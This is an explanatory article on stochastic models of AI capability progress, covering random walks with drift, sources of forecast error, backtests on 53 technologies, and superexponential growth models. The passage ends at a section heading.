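# Stochastic models of AI capability progress and what they imply for forecasts

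## Capability as a quantity with a trend and random shocks

A stochastic model of AI progress treats capability as a number that rises at some average rate, while random shocks push it above or below that trend. Its forecast for 2030 is a probability distribution, which gives the likelihood of different possible values, rather than the single value obtained by extending a trend line through past results. A forecaster can also use the model to calculate how likely AI systems are to reach a given level by a given date. Models of this kind are standard in finance, where they usually describe share prices, but few published AI forecasts use one in full. Most fit a curve to past results and draw the curve's constants at random, which accounts for error in the curve but not for random shocks along the way.

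### Two measures of capability

Such a model needs a capability measure, a number tracked over time as a proxy for what AI systems can do. Much of the current debate relies on two of these measures.

METR, a research nonprofit, publishes time horizons for AI systems. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the measure, which grades tasks by how long they take a skilled person. The paper's 170 tasks come mostly from software work. Some take a person seconds, such as picking the shell script out of four file names, while speeding up a program that tests trading strategies takes eight hours. Let p(t) be the probability that an AI system completes a task that takes a person time t. This probability falls as t grows, and the 50% time horizon is the value of t at which p(t) is one half. METR estimates it by fitting a curve to the system's successes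 and failures. The same curve gives an 80% horizon, which was four to six times shorter in the original results.

A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a person two hours, which AI systems usually finish much faster. The 50% success rate at that length is an average across tasks, not the chance of success on each one. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, an OpenAI system with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on roughly a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

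The second measure is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research organisation Epoch AI. It answers a practical difficulty with benchmarks, the standard tests on which developers compare AI systems. A benchmark separates systems only while they score somewhere in the middle; before that they all fail, and soon afterwards they all pass. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*, got round this by stitching many overlapping benchmarks into one scale, and Epoch AI's *Overview* of the index now counts 41 of them. Each system has a capability C, each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α, and the three fix the expected score:

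expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A system whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The units are arbitrary, like degrees Fahrenheit. Epoch AI's *Methodology* sets the scale by placing Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic system from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

### Doublings as the unit

GPT-2, from 2019, had a time horizon of two seconds. OpenAI's o3, from April 2025, had one of 110 minutes, 3,300 times as long. On a linear chart 30 centimetres tall with o3 at the top, GPT-2 would be less than a tenth of a millimetre above the bottom, and nearly every other model from those years would also be close to it.

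A logarithmic scale solves this problem. Let X be the base-2 logarithm of the horizon in hours. A one-hour horizon gives X = 0, two hours give 1, four hours give 2, and half an hour gives −1, so an increase of one in X is always one doubling. If the horizon doubles at regular intervals, the graph of X against time is a straight line whose slope is the number of doublings a year, or 365 divided by the doubling time in days. Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of 207 days for 2019 to 2025, or 1.8 doublings a year. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which used a larger set of tasks, put it at 131 days for systems released since 2023, or 2.8 a year. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) puts the doubling time after that update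 at roughly 3.6 months, or 3.3 doublings a year, and the horizon of the leading systems at about a working week.

Epoch AI's *FAQ* describes the ECI scale as linear, meaning that a ten-point gain should be equally impressive anywhere on it, so the ECI needs no logarithm. According to Epoch AI, the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models (systems that work through a problem at length before answering) appeared. When Epoch AI launched the index, five points corresponded roughly to one doubling of the time horizon. At that rate, 14 points a year is 2.8 doublings a year, the same as METR's figure. This match is weaker confirmation than it looks, because the five-point conversion comes from lining up the two measures.

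### Adding chance

Actual progress has been less even than either line. GPT-4 scored 126.2 on the ECI in March 2023, and almost a year passed before another system scored higher, at 126.5. Late in 2024 the best score rose six points in three months, a gain that would take five months at the average rate. A stochastic model includes such pauses and jumps in what it describes, while fitting a line treats them as scatter.

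In the simplest version, X gains a fixed average amount plus a random shock each quarter, starting from wherever the previous quarter ended. This is a random walk with drift. Its continuous counterpart uses Brownian motion, written W(t), which starts at zero and whose changes over separate periods are independent. The change over a period of length t follows a bell curve with mean zero and variance t, so its typical size is the square root of t. The variances of independent shocks add, so four quarterly shocks with a variance of ¼ each make a yearly shock with a variance of 1. The yearly shock is typically twice the size of a quarterly one, rather than four times, because good and bad quarters partly cancel.

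With that in hand, the whole model fits in one line, a stochastic differential equation (SDE):

dX = μ dt + σ dW

Over a very short time dt, X changes by the drift μ times dt, plus the volatility σ times a small random shock dW. Drift is measured in doublings per year. Volatility is measured in doublings per square root of a year, because the typical shock grows with the square root of time. If μ and σ are constant, the solution is X(t) = X(0) + μt + σW(t), a straight line plus an accumulating random part.

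This example builds a path by hand, using METR's post-2023 drift of 2.8 doublings a year and a volatility of 1, a round number chosen for illustration rather than estimated. A quarter is 0.25 years, so the drift adds 2.8 × 0.25 = 0.7 doublings each quarter. The shock is 1 × √0.25 = 0.5, times a random draw from the standard bell curve. The path starts at a horizon of one hour, so X = 0. If the first draw is +0.4, the shock is +0.20, X rises by 0.90, and the horizon becomes 2^0.90, or about 1.9 hours. If the second draw is −1.2, the shock is −0.60, so X rises by only 0.10 and the horizon rises to 2.0 hours. Path A in the table continues this way for five quarters, and path B uses other draws.

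| Quarter | Drift alone: horizon | Path A: shock | Path A: horizon | Path B: shock | Path B: horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 h | +0.20 | 1.9 h | −0.40 | 1.2 h |
| 2 | 2.6 h | −0.60 | 2.0 h | +0.75 | 3.4 h |
| 3 | 4.3 h | +0.45 | 4.4 h | +0.30 | 6.7 h |
| 4 | 7.0 h | +0.10 | 7.7 h | −0.10 | 10.2 h |
| 5 | 11.3 h | −0.30 | 10.2 h | +0.55 | 24.3 h |

Both paths use the same equation and constants, but after fifteen months one horizon is more than twice the other. Path B is not unusual, since it ends about one standard deviation above the drift. Over many such paths, nine in ten would end between roughly 3 and 40 hours.

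The shocks are also permanent, so Path A's bad second quarter makes every later horizon about a third shorter than it would have been. A forecaster who extends a trend line assumes instead that you can't learn anything about the next system from one that falls below the line. These assumptions give different estimates for GPT-5.2 Pro's score on the ECI. GPT-5 Pro scored 150.3 in October 2025, about two points below Epoch AI's line. Adding 14 points a year to that score gives 152.8 for 11 December, when GPT-5.2 Pro was released, while the line gives 155.0. GPT-5.2 Pro scored 155.1. The line was closer, but Epoch AI fitted it afterwards to data that included that score, and both models' scores are uncertain by about two points either way.

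With these constants, X falls in about one in every twelve quarters, whereas the best score so far can stall but never drop. The random walk is therefore better understood as a model of underlying capability than of the best score so far.

### What the shocks could be

Irregular releases are the most visible candidate for a source of random shocks. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* examines the jump in capability that came with Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in 2026, but allows that the system may be an outlier and that Anthropic could easily have announced it much earlier or later. But timing alone is a poor example of a shock that accumulates, because if a company releases one system three months late and its successor on schedule, the delay has no lasting effect.

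Discoveries have a more lasting effect, because later systems build on them. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026), a theoretical paper on self-improving AI, derives how uncertain the date of runaway growth is when progress comes in separate ideas. The range of dates is narrow if there are many small ideas, but wide, with a long tail of late dates, if there are a few large ones. Brownian motion suits the case of many small ideas, because the sum of many small independent changes tends towards a bell curve. It is a poor fit for a breakthrough that arrives once in several years.

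Investment is the third possible source of shocks. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites an estimate that better algorithms account for 46% of the growth in time horizons and growing computing power for the rest. If that is right, and the drift is 2.8 doublings a year, time horizons would grow by about 1.5 fewer doublings in a year when computing power stopped growing. But shocks to spending probably come in runs, because cancelling a data centre reduces computing power for years, and this would violate the equation's assumption that each shock is independent of the last.

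### Four reasons a forecast can miss

The random term covers only one source of forecast error, process noise, which is randomness in progress itself. For example, if the Mythos Preview jump was real and brought eight months of progress in two, and later systems keep the gain, capability will stay six months ahead of schedule, or 1.4 doublings higher. Process noise spreads the possible values of X by σ√T after T years. With a volatility of 1, that spread is one doubling after one year and two after four years.

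Measurement noise is error in a single reading and does not affect the true path of capability. In a note on the limits of its method, METR (2026) gives the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 as 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, a span of three and a half doublings. When METR moved from 170 tasks to 228, its estimate for GPT-5 rose from 138 minutes to 214 and its estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6, though neither system had changed. This error adds the same amount of uncertainty to a forecast for next month as to one for the next decade, but it grows when systems become too capable for the tests. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which had nearly exhausted the task set.

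Forecasts are also subject to parameter uncertainty, because the model's true constants are unknown. METR's 95% interval for the post-2023 doubling time runs from 107 to 161 days, which corresponds to a drift of 2.3 to 3.4 doublings a year. An error in the drift adds the same amount to the forecast error every year, so its effect grows in proportion to T. The interval probably understates the uncertainty, because it takes the starting year as given. METR gets a doubling time of 89 days, or 4.1 doublings a year, from the same tasks when it counts only systems released since 2024.

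The remaining source of uncertainty is the model's shape, since the drift may not be constant. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) fits METR's data with S-shaped curves and concludes that capability will level off in the near future unless there is another breakthrough on the scale of reasoning models. METR replies to such fits that the early part of an S-curve looks just like an exponential, so small differences in the data produce very different ceilings. The measurements of November 2026, nine months after that paper, show no levelling off. The error from a wrong shape appears mostly late in a forecast, and no general rule describes how it grows. If progress stopped one year into a forecast, the straight line would be exactly right after one year and 8.4 doublings too high after four, a factor of more than 300. If the drift rose steadily, the error would grow with the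 square of T, and it could grow faster still if capability gains sped up further gains.

| Source | Growth with forecast length T | After 1 year (doublings) | After 4 years (doublings) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process noise, volatility 1 | √T | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Measurement noise, one reading | none | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Parameter uncertainty, drift only | T | 0.3 | 1.2 |
| Wrong shape, progress stops after year 1 | depends on the true shape | 0 | 8.4 |

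The first three rows are standard deviations, the second and third calculated from METR's intervals. The last row is an error, not a standard deviation. If the first three sources are independent, their variances add, and the combined standard deviation after four years is 2.4 doublings. A 90% range then extends about four doublings in either direction, or a factor of 15 up or down. Process noise is larger at first, but parameter uncertainty overtakes it after about eleven years on these numbers, or after less than three if the volatility is half as large. The volatility, which is the hardest of these constants to estimate, therefore determines which of the two matters more in a forecast of ordinary length.

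Epoch AI's band around the ECI trend leaves out process noise, the random shocks that accumulate over time. Epoch AI builds the band by refitting the trend line to 500 resampled versions of the data and adding the scatter of systems around each line. The band widens from 8.0 points in June 2026 to 10.1 points in January 2027. The method has no term for accumulating shocks, so all of that widening comes from uncertainty about the trend line.

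### One number for many abilities

These models assume that capability is one quantity. Ho and colleagues concede that a single number per system is an over-simplification. METR has found similar exponential trends outside software but at different levels, and it expects time horizons across all economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude. A path for X built from programming tasks therefore describes only programming, and using it to forecast progress in medicine or law requires a further argument.

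Even within software, the choice of scale affects how steady progress looks. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data and estimated how hard each task is for AI systems, as opposed to how long it takes a person. Difficulty hardly rises between about 2 and 30 minutes of human time. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases, or 3.3 doublings. If a system improved at a steady pace, its time horizon would grow quickly through this range, and a modeller who watched only the horizon would attribute the burst to positive shocks or a higher drift.

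## Steady exponential growth with shocks that accumulate

The two forecasts for GPT-5.2 Pro differed because a system's distance from the trend line on a chart of AI progress can be interpreted as either temporary or lasting. It may be a temporary error, in which case the next system should land back near the line, or a lasting change, in which case growth continues at the same rate from the latest system's level. If the newest time horizon is one doubling below the line, the two forecasts differ by a factor of two at every future date.

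### A fixed line or a moving start

In symbols, with X the logarithm of the horizon as before, the two readings are

fixed line: X(t) = a + μt + e(t)

random walk with drift: X(t) = X(t−1) + μ + n(t)

where e and n are independent random terms with mean zero. Substituting the second equation into itself again and again gives X(t) = X(0) + μt + n(1) + n(2) + … + n(t), which is the same line plus the sum of every shock so far. Economists call the first process trend-stationary and the second difference-stationary. Measurement noise behaves like e and process noise like n, so real capability data contain both, but when the constants are known only the second makes errors grow with the length of the forecast.

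The changes from one reading to the next should distinguish the two processes. When readings scatter around a fixed line, a low reading makes the change before it small and the change after it large, so neighbouring changes have a correlation of −½, whereas in a random walk they are uncorrelated. But it takes a long series to tell the difference. In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) judged most of their series, which often covered 15 or 20 years, much too short for the standard tests, and instead compared the methods by how well they forecast.

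The choice between a trend line and a random walk matters most for the error bars. In *Forecasting with Difference-stationary and Trend-stationary Models*, Clements and Hendry (2000) tested the effect of choosing wrongly by simulating series of 100 steps, with growth of 2.5% a step and shocks of 5%. When a random walk had produced the data, fitting a line gave a standard error of 0.04 percentage points for the growth rate, but the estimates actually varied by 0.51 points, twelve times as much. The usual formula understates the error because it treats every point as independent evidence, even though a random walk stays on one side of any line for long stretches. Fitting a random walk to data scattered around a line produced a standard error ten times too large.

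The central forecasts are less affected. On random-walk data, the squared error of a fitted line's long-range forecasts is only about a fifth larger than that of the random-walk model. For forecasts one step ahead, after 200 steps of data, it is 28 times as large, because the line's forecast doesn't start from the latest value.

Economic history does not clearly favour either equation. On British national income from 1870 to 1993, Clements and Hendry found that the plain fixed line was the least accurate of four methods up to 50 years ahead. Lines did better beyond that, but this result rests on few forecasts. The line's 95% bands were generally too narrow and the random walk's too wide. The two models can also agree on the growth rate but differ on how uncertain it is. In a textbook example from *Stochastic and deterministic trends*, both estimate that visitors to Australia grew by 0.17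 million a year between 1980 and 2010, but the standard error is 0.009 million around a line and 0.039 million when shocks accumulate.

### The median and the mean

If X follows the continuous random walk dX = μ dt + σ dW, then the horizon itself, H = 2^X, follows geometric Brownian motion:

H(t) = H(0) × 2^(μt + σW(t))

As an equation for the change in H over a short time, this becomes

dH = (g + s²/2) H dt + s H dW

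where g and s are the drift and volatility in natural logarithms, 0.69 times their values in doublings.

The extra s²/2 comes from the difference between the median and the mean. If a one-hour horizon is equally likely to double or halve, the middle of the distribution is still one hour, but the average is an hour and a quarter, because doubling adds more time than halving removes. For the whole process, the median is H(0) × 2^(μt), the same as the trend line, and the mean is larger by a factor of e^(s²t/2). With a volatility of 1, the mean exceeds the median by 27% after one year and is 2.1 times the median after three. Most of the excess comes from a few very fast paths.

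Uncertainty about the drift widens this gap further. If the forecaster must also estimate the volatility, the tails become so heavy that the mean horizon is infinite at any forecast length. Farmer and Lafond therefore forecast the median, which doesn't require an estimate of the volatility.

### How fast forecast errors should grow

Their formula for the size of forecast errors takes only a few steps to derive. Time runs in equal steps, and each shock has standard deviation σ. The forecaster estimates the drift as the average of the last m changes. All the intermediate values cancel in that average, which leaves

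estimated drift = (latest value − value m steps earlier) / m

so only two readings matter. Nau, in *Notes on the random walk model*, warns for this reason that the estimate is very sensitive to how much history goes into it.

The forecast for τ steps ahead is the latest value plus τ times the estimated drift. The truth will be the latest value, plus τ times the real drift, plus the next τ shocks. Subtracting one from the other gives

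error = τ × (real drift − estimated drift) + sum of the next τ shocks

The sum of τ independent shocks has variance τσ². The estimated drift is an average of m changes, so its variance is σ²/m, and multiplying the drift by τ multiplies the variance by τ². The estimated drift depends on past shocks and the sum depends on future ones, so they are independent and their variances add up to σ²(τ + τ²/m).

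In practice σ is unknown too. Dividing the squared error by the estimated σ² gives a normalised squared error, whose average is

(m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m)

The τ term is process noise, which would remain even with unlimited data. The τ²/m term is parameter uncertainty, which arises because only m steps have been observed. The two are equal when τ = m, so each contributes half the variance when the forecast horizon is as long as the data record. The factor in front accounts for uncertainty in σ. With few observed changes, the estimate of σ is sometimes far too small, and dividing by it produces an enormous normalised error. The factor is 2 for five changes and 1.07 for thirty, and with only three the mean squared normalised error is infinite. Because σ is estimated, the normalised errors follow Student's t distribution, which has heavier tails than the normal distribution.

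The formula contains neither the drift nor the volatility, so errors in forecasting the price of beer and the price of transistors should follow the same curve, and a researcher can pool them.

So far each shock has been independent of the last. Farmer and Lafond also let part of one year's surprise carry into the next:

X(t) − X(t−1) = μ + v(t) + θv(t−1)

With θ = 0.63, for example, neighbouring changes have a correlation of 0.45. The forecaster goes on using the simple method, and the expected normalised squared error becomes approximately

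(m − 1)/(m − 3) × A / (1 + θ²), where A = −2θ + (1 + 2(m − 1)θ/m + θ²)(τ + τ²/m)

For long forecasts from long series, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) approximates the effect of correlated shocks on forecast variance by multiplying τ + τ²/m by (1 + θ)²/(1 + θ²). That factor is 1.9 for θ = 0.63, which widens the error bars by 38% because shocks that run in the same direction cancel less often.

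### The backtest on 53 technologies

Farmer and Lafond tested the formula on the yearly costs or prices of 53 technologies, most from a database at the Santa Fe Institute. About three-quarters are industrial chemicals and metals. The rest include transistors, hard disks, solar panels, DNA sequencing, beer and milk. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies but excluded 13, including crude oil and nuclear power, that had no statistically significant trend of improvement. The results therefore apply to technologies already known to be improving.

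For each technology, they took every possible past date, estimated the drift and volatility from the five yearly changes before it, and forecast each later year in the data, up to 20 years ahead. This produced 6,391 forecasts. Because many of these overlap and share errors, they judged the results against thousands of simulated copies of the whole data set rather than against standard statistical tables.

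The errors grew with forecast length much as τ + τ²/m predicts, but with independent shocks the formula gave squared errors about half as large as the real ones. Setting θ to 0.63 made the formula match the errors at nearly every range from one year to twenty. This result is weaker because Farmer and Lafond chose 0.63 to match the errors. When they estimated θ from the individual series and averaged, they got 0.25, and they could reject that value based on the forecast errors, at significance levels between 0.1% and about 1%. The fit of one chosen number across twenty forecast lengths is still good evidence for the shape of the curve, but that number may reflect other faults in the model as well as true correlation.

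Some of the correlation may come from how people record costs. Many of the yearly figures are averages over the year, and averaging a random walk creates correlation between neighbouring changes, equivalent to a θ of about 0.27. Data on AI systems with exact release dates would not show this effect.

The random walk also forecast better on average than a line fitted to the same history, especially at short range. Its errors fell as the window grew from 4 changes to 16, roughly as expected if drift and volatility stay constant. Forecasts more than about eleven years ahead showed signs of bias, with actual progress slightly slower than forecast. Some of the technologies went through clear changes of trend during these years, and the measured errors include the effect of those changes. Farmer and Lafond concluded that such breaks were not large or common enough to make forecasting useless.

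They also used the method to forecast solar panel prices from 33 years of data. Prices had fallen by about 10% a year but were volatile enough to leave a 5% chance that a panel would cost more in 2030 than in 2013.

### Faster technologies are less steady

Technologies that improved faster also had larger shocks. A linear fit across the 53 technologies gives a volatility of about 0.03 + 0.76 × drift, with both measured in halvings of cost, and accounts for 87% of the variation. The cost of DNA sequencing halved about 1.2 times a year, and its volatility was also 1.2. For milk both numbers were near 0.03. Farmer and Lafond knew of no prior reason to expect the link. They suggest that investment in technology may trade risk against return, as in finance, or that rapid improvement amplifies fluctuations. The slope depends heavily on a few fast-improving technologies, since all but five of the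 53 got cheaper by less than 12% a year.

The relation offers a rough check on the volatility of 1 used so far for AI. At a drift of 2.8 doublings a year, the straight line implies a volatility of about 2.2, and a curved fit to the same technologies gives 1.2. Both are extrapolations, because 2.8 is more than twice the rate of the fastest technology in the set. They also apply a relation fitted to halvings of cost to doublings of the time horizon, which is a different measure. The ratio of volatility to drift is easier to compare across measures, because rescaling a measure multiplies both by the same factor. A volatility of 1 with a drift of 2.8 gives a ratio of 0.36, lower than for any of the 53 technologies. The ratio for transistors, among the steadiest, was 0.48. If AI resembles these technologies at all, 1 is a low guess, but volatility would have to be estimated from AI data to see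 whether they support a higher value.

### Forecasting from production instead of time

All these forecasts use only the calendar, but a forecast can also use a cause of progress, such as production. Under Wright's law, also called an experience curve, costs fall by a fixed fraction each time cumulative production doubles. Lafond and colleagues backtested it on 51 technologies of the same kinds, and it did only slightly better than the random walk, even though they gave it future production figures that a real forecaster wouldn't have.

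The reason is that total production grows too smoothly to add much information. If yearly production grows by 10% a year with random shocks, the total to date fluctuates less than a quarter as much as production itself. The total therefore rises almost steadily over time, so using it as the predictor gives almost the same forecast as using time. The study also weakens the case for strongly correlated shocks. It used an average correlation parameter of 0.19, and found that values chosen to fit the errors, around 0.4, changed with the length of the window. The study interprets this as a sign that the constants drift or that the model is slightly wrong. It also warns that its series come from published experience curves, which probably makes the sample unrepresentative.

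A model of AI progress could use computing power in place of production. While computing power grows steadily, such a model should forecast little better than one based on time alone, and it would be useful only if investment sped up or stalled. Very little data is available to fit it. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, audited the public record of 62 AI systems up to August 2026 and found only seven with both an estimate of training compute and a METR time horizon.

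### An example at the scale of AI

Suppose drift is estimated at 2.8 doublings a year from three years of data, volatility is 1, and the forecast is for three years ahead. In years, m = 3 and τ = 3, so the variance is 3 + 9/3 = 6 and the standard deviation is about 2.4 doublings. Counting in quarters gives the same answer, because m and τ both become 12 while the variance of each shock is divided by four.

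If the horizon starts at 40 hours, or one working week, the median forecast for three years later is 13,500 hours, or nearly seven working years. The 90% range runs from five months to 110 years of work. The mean is 4.2 times the median, about 29 working years, so a forecaster who reported the mean without saying so would appear to expect much faster progress than one who reported the median.

These figures hold only if the volatility is known. If the forecaster estimates it from the twelve quarterly changes, the variance is multiplied by (m − 1)/(m − 3), or 11/9, and the standard deviation rises from 2.4 to 2.7. If yearly shocks to AI were also as correlated as those in the backtest, with θ at 0.63, the standard deviation of 2.4 would become about 3. A volatility of 2.2 would raise it to more than 5.

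A forecaster who fits a line to the same data gets a much narrower band. If a random walk with these constants produces thirteen quarterly readings without measurement noise, the readings typically scatter around a fitted line by half a doubling. Applying the usual regression formula to that scatter gives the last column of the table, where all entries are standard deviations in doublings.

| Years ahead | Accumulated shocks | Error in drift | Random walk, total | Fitted line, as reported |
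|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 1.4 | 1.2 | 1.8 | 0.7 |
| 3 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 2.4 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 2.2 | 2.9 | 3.7 | 1.1 |

If the data come from a random walk, the line's forecast for three years ahead has a true standard deviation of 2.7 doublings, more than three times what the formula gives. A band meant to contain the outcome 90% of the time would contain it less than half the time. If the half-doubling of scatter is only measurement noise around a fixed line, the narrow band is correct and the random walk's band is too wide. Thirteen readings are rarely enough to tell the two cases apart.

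METR makes its interval for the trend by resampling tasks and test runs, so the interval reflects how much the slope might change with another set of tasks, but not how much it might have changed if progress itself had gone differently. An earlier calculation used that interval to put the uncertainty in the drift at about 0.3 doublings a year, while the random walk gives 0.6 for three years of data.

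### From unit costs to benchmarks

The backtest used costs, which are measured in stable units. A dollar per watt meant much the same in 1990 as in 2010, although Farmer and Lafond admit that some of their products, such as televisions, changed a great deal in quality. A time horizon, by contrast, depends on the tasks used to measure it. Costa compared the seven systems that METR had measured on both its old and its new task set, and found that one doubling on the old scale corresponds to about 1.2 doublings on the new one (95% interval 1.02 to 1.39). Changing the tasks therefore rescales drift and volatility together, and joining old readings to new ones puts a bend in the trend that does not reflect progress. The scale is also least reliable for the longest tasks. METR had timed people on only five of its 31 tasks that take eight hours or more and had estimated the times for the rest, and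 it calls readings above 16 hours unreliable on that task set.

Errors at the top of the scale are especially harmful to a random-walk forecast, because it starts from the latest reading and also uses that reading to estimate the drift. Suppose the latest horizon is one doubling too high. With three years of data, the estimated drift is then too high by a third of a doubling a year, and the forecast for three years ahead is two doublings too high. In March 2026 METR corrected an error in its statistical model, which lowered the horizons of recent systems by up to 20% and of earlier ones by less, according to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026). A 20% reduction is about a third of a doubling, so the error would have made the same three-year forecast roughly two-thirds of a doubling too high. A fitted line averages over many readings, so an error in any single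 one affects it less. When the data contain both accumulating shocks and measurement errors, the better forecast therefore lies somewhere between the two methods.

Irregular release dates are a fairly small problem for a random walk model, because the change over any gap has a mean and a variance proportional to the gap's length. The variance of the forecast error is therefore σ²(τ + τ²/D), with σ and τ now in years and D the number of years the data cover. This variance does not depend on the number of systems. Thirty releases in three years would give a better estimate of the volatility than six, but estimating the drift better requires data over a longer period. Missing systems are a bigger problem. In spring 2026 METR listed Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.3 among recent models without a time horizon, and it warns against treating its measurements as a complete record of the most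 capable systems.

An AI forecaster also cannot pool errors across dozens of separate technologies, which is what made the backtest convincing. The available measures of AI cover many of the same systems, and Costa traced 52 of the 71 quantitative results in the audit to METR's time-horizon programme. If that programme's tasks have a bias, those 52 results share it.

The remaining assumption is that drift is constant. Extending a trend on Ho and colleagues' scale from September 2024 would have slightly underestimated later progress. A larger change may have begun a year later. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI is speeding up AI research at the company. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that scores on AECI, a benchmark index for Anthropic's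 models, have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. METR's broader estimate is that capabilities are advancing twice as fast, with an interval of about 1.3 to 3, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). Outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

A random walk with constant drift can produce a fast year by chance. Suppose time horizons sped up by the same factor of 1.9, from 2.8 doublings to 5.3 in a year. At a volatility of 1, that would be a shock of two and a half standard deviations, which should happen about once in 170 years. At the volatility of 2.2 implied by the fastest-improving technologies, it would be slightly more than one standard deviation and would happen about once in eight years. Formal tests for a changed trend have the same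 problem, because they also need an estimate of how large ordinary shocks are.

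## Growth that accelerates with its own level

In a random walk with constant drift, an unusually fast year is luck, and growth then returns to its usual rate. But some quantities grow faster as they get larger. For example, a bigger economy can support more inventors, and their inventions make the economy bigger still. In a model of this kind of growth, the drift must rise with the level. The most thorough attempt to fit such a model with random shocks uses data on world economic output since 10,000 BCE, not data on AI.

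### Why the curve reaches infinity

Let y be the quantity itself, not its logarithm. The simplest equation with this kind of feedback is

dy/dt = s·y^(1+B)

Dividing by y gives the growth rate, s·y^B. If B is zero, the growth rate is always s and growth is exponential. If B is negative, the growth rate falls as y rises. If B is positive, growth is superexponential, which means the doubling time shrinks as y rises.

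A change of variable solves the equation. Let z = y^(−B), which falls as y rises if B is positive. By the chain rule,

dz/dt = −B·y^(−B−1) × s·y^(1+B) = −sB

The powers of y cancel, so z falls in a straight line, z(t) = z(0) − sBt. A falling straight line reaches zero, and when z is zero, y is infinite. This happens at

t_c = y(0)^(−B) / (sB)

and the path up to that date is y(t) = [sB(t_c − t)]^(−1/B), a hyperbolic curve. The time left also equals 1 divided by B times the current growth rate. With B = 1 and growth of 2% a year, infinity is 50 years away.

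The reason is easier to see from the doubling times. Each doubling takes 2^(−B) times as long as the one before, so with B = 1, doublings that take 32 years, 16 years, 8 years and so on all fit into 64 years. Any positive B fits infinitely many doublings into a finite time. With B = 0.1, each doubling takes 93% as long as the last, and the whole series takes about 15 times as long as the first doubling. No real quantity becomes infinite, so the model must stop holding before that point.

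### The population forecast for 13 November 2026

In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and his colleagues Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot fitted this curve to 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to the 1950s. Their estimate of B was almost exactly 1, so population was inversely proportional to the number of years left before the explosion date. The curve typically missed the population estimates by only 7%. They estimated the explosion date as late 2026, plus or minus five and a half years, and named Friday 13 November, which was von Foerster's birthday. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen says in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs, 2026) that the exact day was a joke.

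The formula predicted population well for three decades. The historian Alan MacEachern, whom Gibbs also interviewed, dates its first serious errors to around 1993. The errors then grew quickly. As Shendruk (2026) explains in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, the formula implied a population that doubled every five years by 2016 and every six months by the end of 2025. For 2019 it gives more than 20 billion people, about three times the real number. When the predicted date came, the population was just over 8 billion.

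Cohen's explanation is that von Foerster did not allow for people choosing to have fewer children. Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, objects that von Foerster never believed the date and expected some limit or control to hold population down. Even so, the forecast shows how a good fit can mislead. The margin of five and a half years covered error in the curve's constants, but not the chance that population would stop following the curve. Two thousand years of close agreement gave no sign that this was about to happen.

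### Adding shocks to the equation

The 1960 curve also left no room for chance. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, added it, and replaced population with gross world product (GWP), the value of everything the world produces in a year. David Roodman was then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. His stochastic differential equation is

dy = (s·y^(1+B) + δ·y) dt + σ·y^(1+B/2) dW

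Dividing by y gives a growth rate with three parts: the scale term s·y^B, a constant δ, and a random shock of typical size σ·y^(B/2). A negative δ represents steady losses, such as forgotten skills. W is Brownian motion, as in the random walk.

Shocks have larger consequences here than in a random walk with constant drift, where they do not change the growth rate. In Roodman's model, a plague lowers the growth rate because a smaller economy grows more slowly, and an early invention raises it. Small differences in ancient times can therefore shift the date of an industrial revolution by thousands of years.

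Roodman chose the odd-looking power in the shock term because it keeps the equation solvable. The substitution z = y^(−B) works again, but the ordinary chain rule needs an extra term when a path is random. Over a short time, the square of a Brownian change averages dt, which is too large to ignore. Itô's rule adds half the second derivative times the squared change:

dz = −B·y^(−B−1) dy + ½·B(B+1)·y^(−B−2) (dy)²

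Here (dy)² is σ²·y^(2+B) dt, so the powers of y in the last term cancel and leave a constant. The scale term also becomes a constant, as before, and the shock becomes proportional to the square root of z. The result is

dz = (bz + c) dt + √(2az) dW

with a = σ²B²/2, b = −Bδ and c = −Bs + σ²B(B+1)/2. With any other power in the shock term, some y would remain and the trick would fail.

This is a square-root diffusion, which William Feller solved in 1951 and which financial modellers use for interest rates under the name Cox–Ingersoll–Ross. y explodes when z reaches zero. Feller's equation allows a path either to bounce off zero or to stay there. Roodman fitted both versions, and the one in which paths stay at zero, making explosions permanent, matched the data better.

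### Estimating the constants

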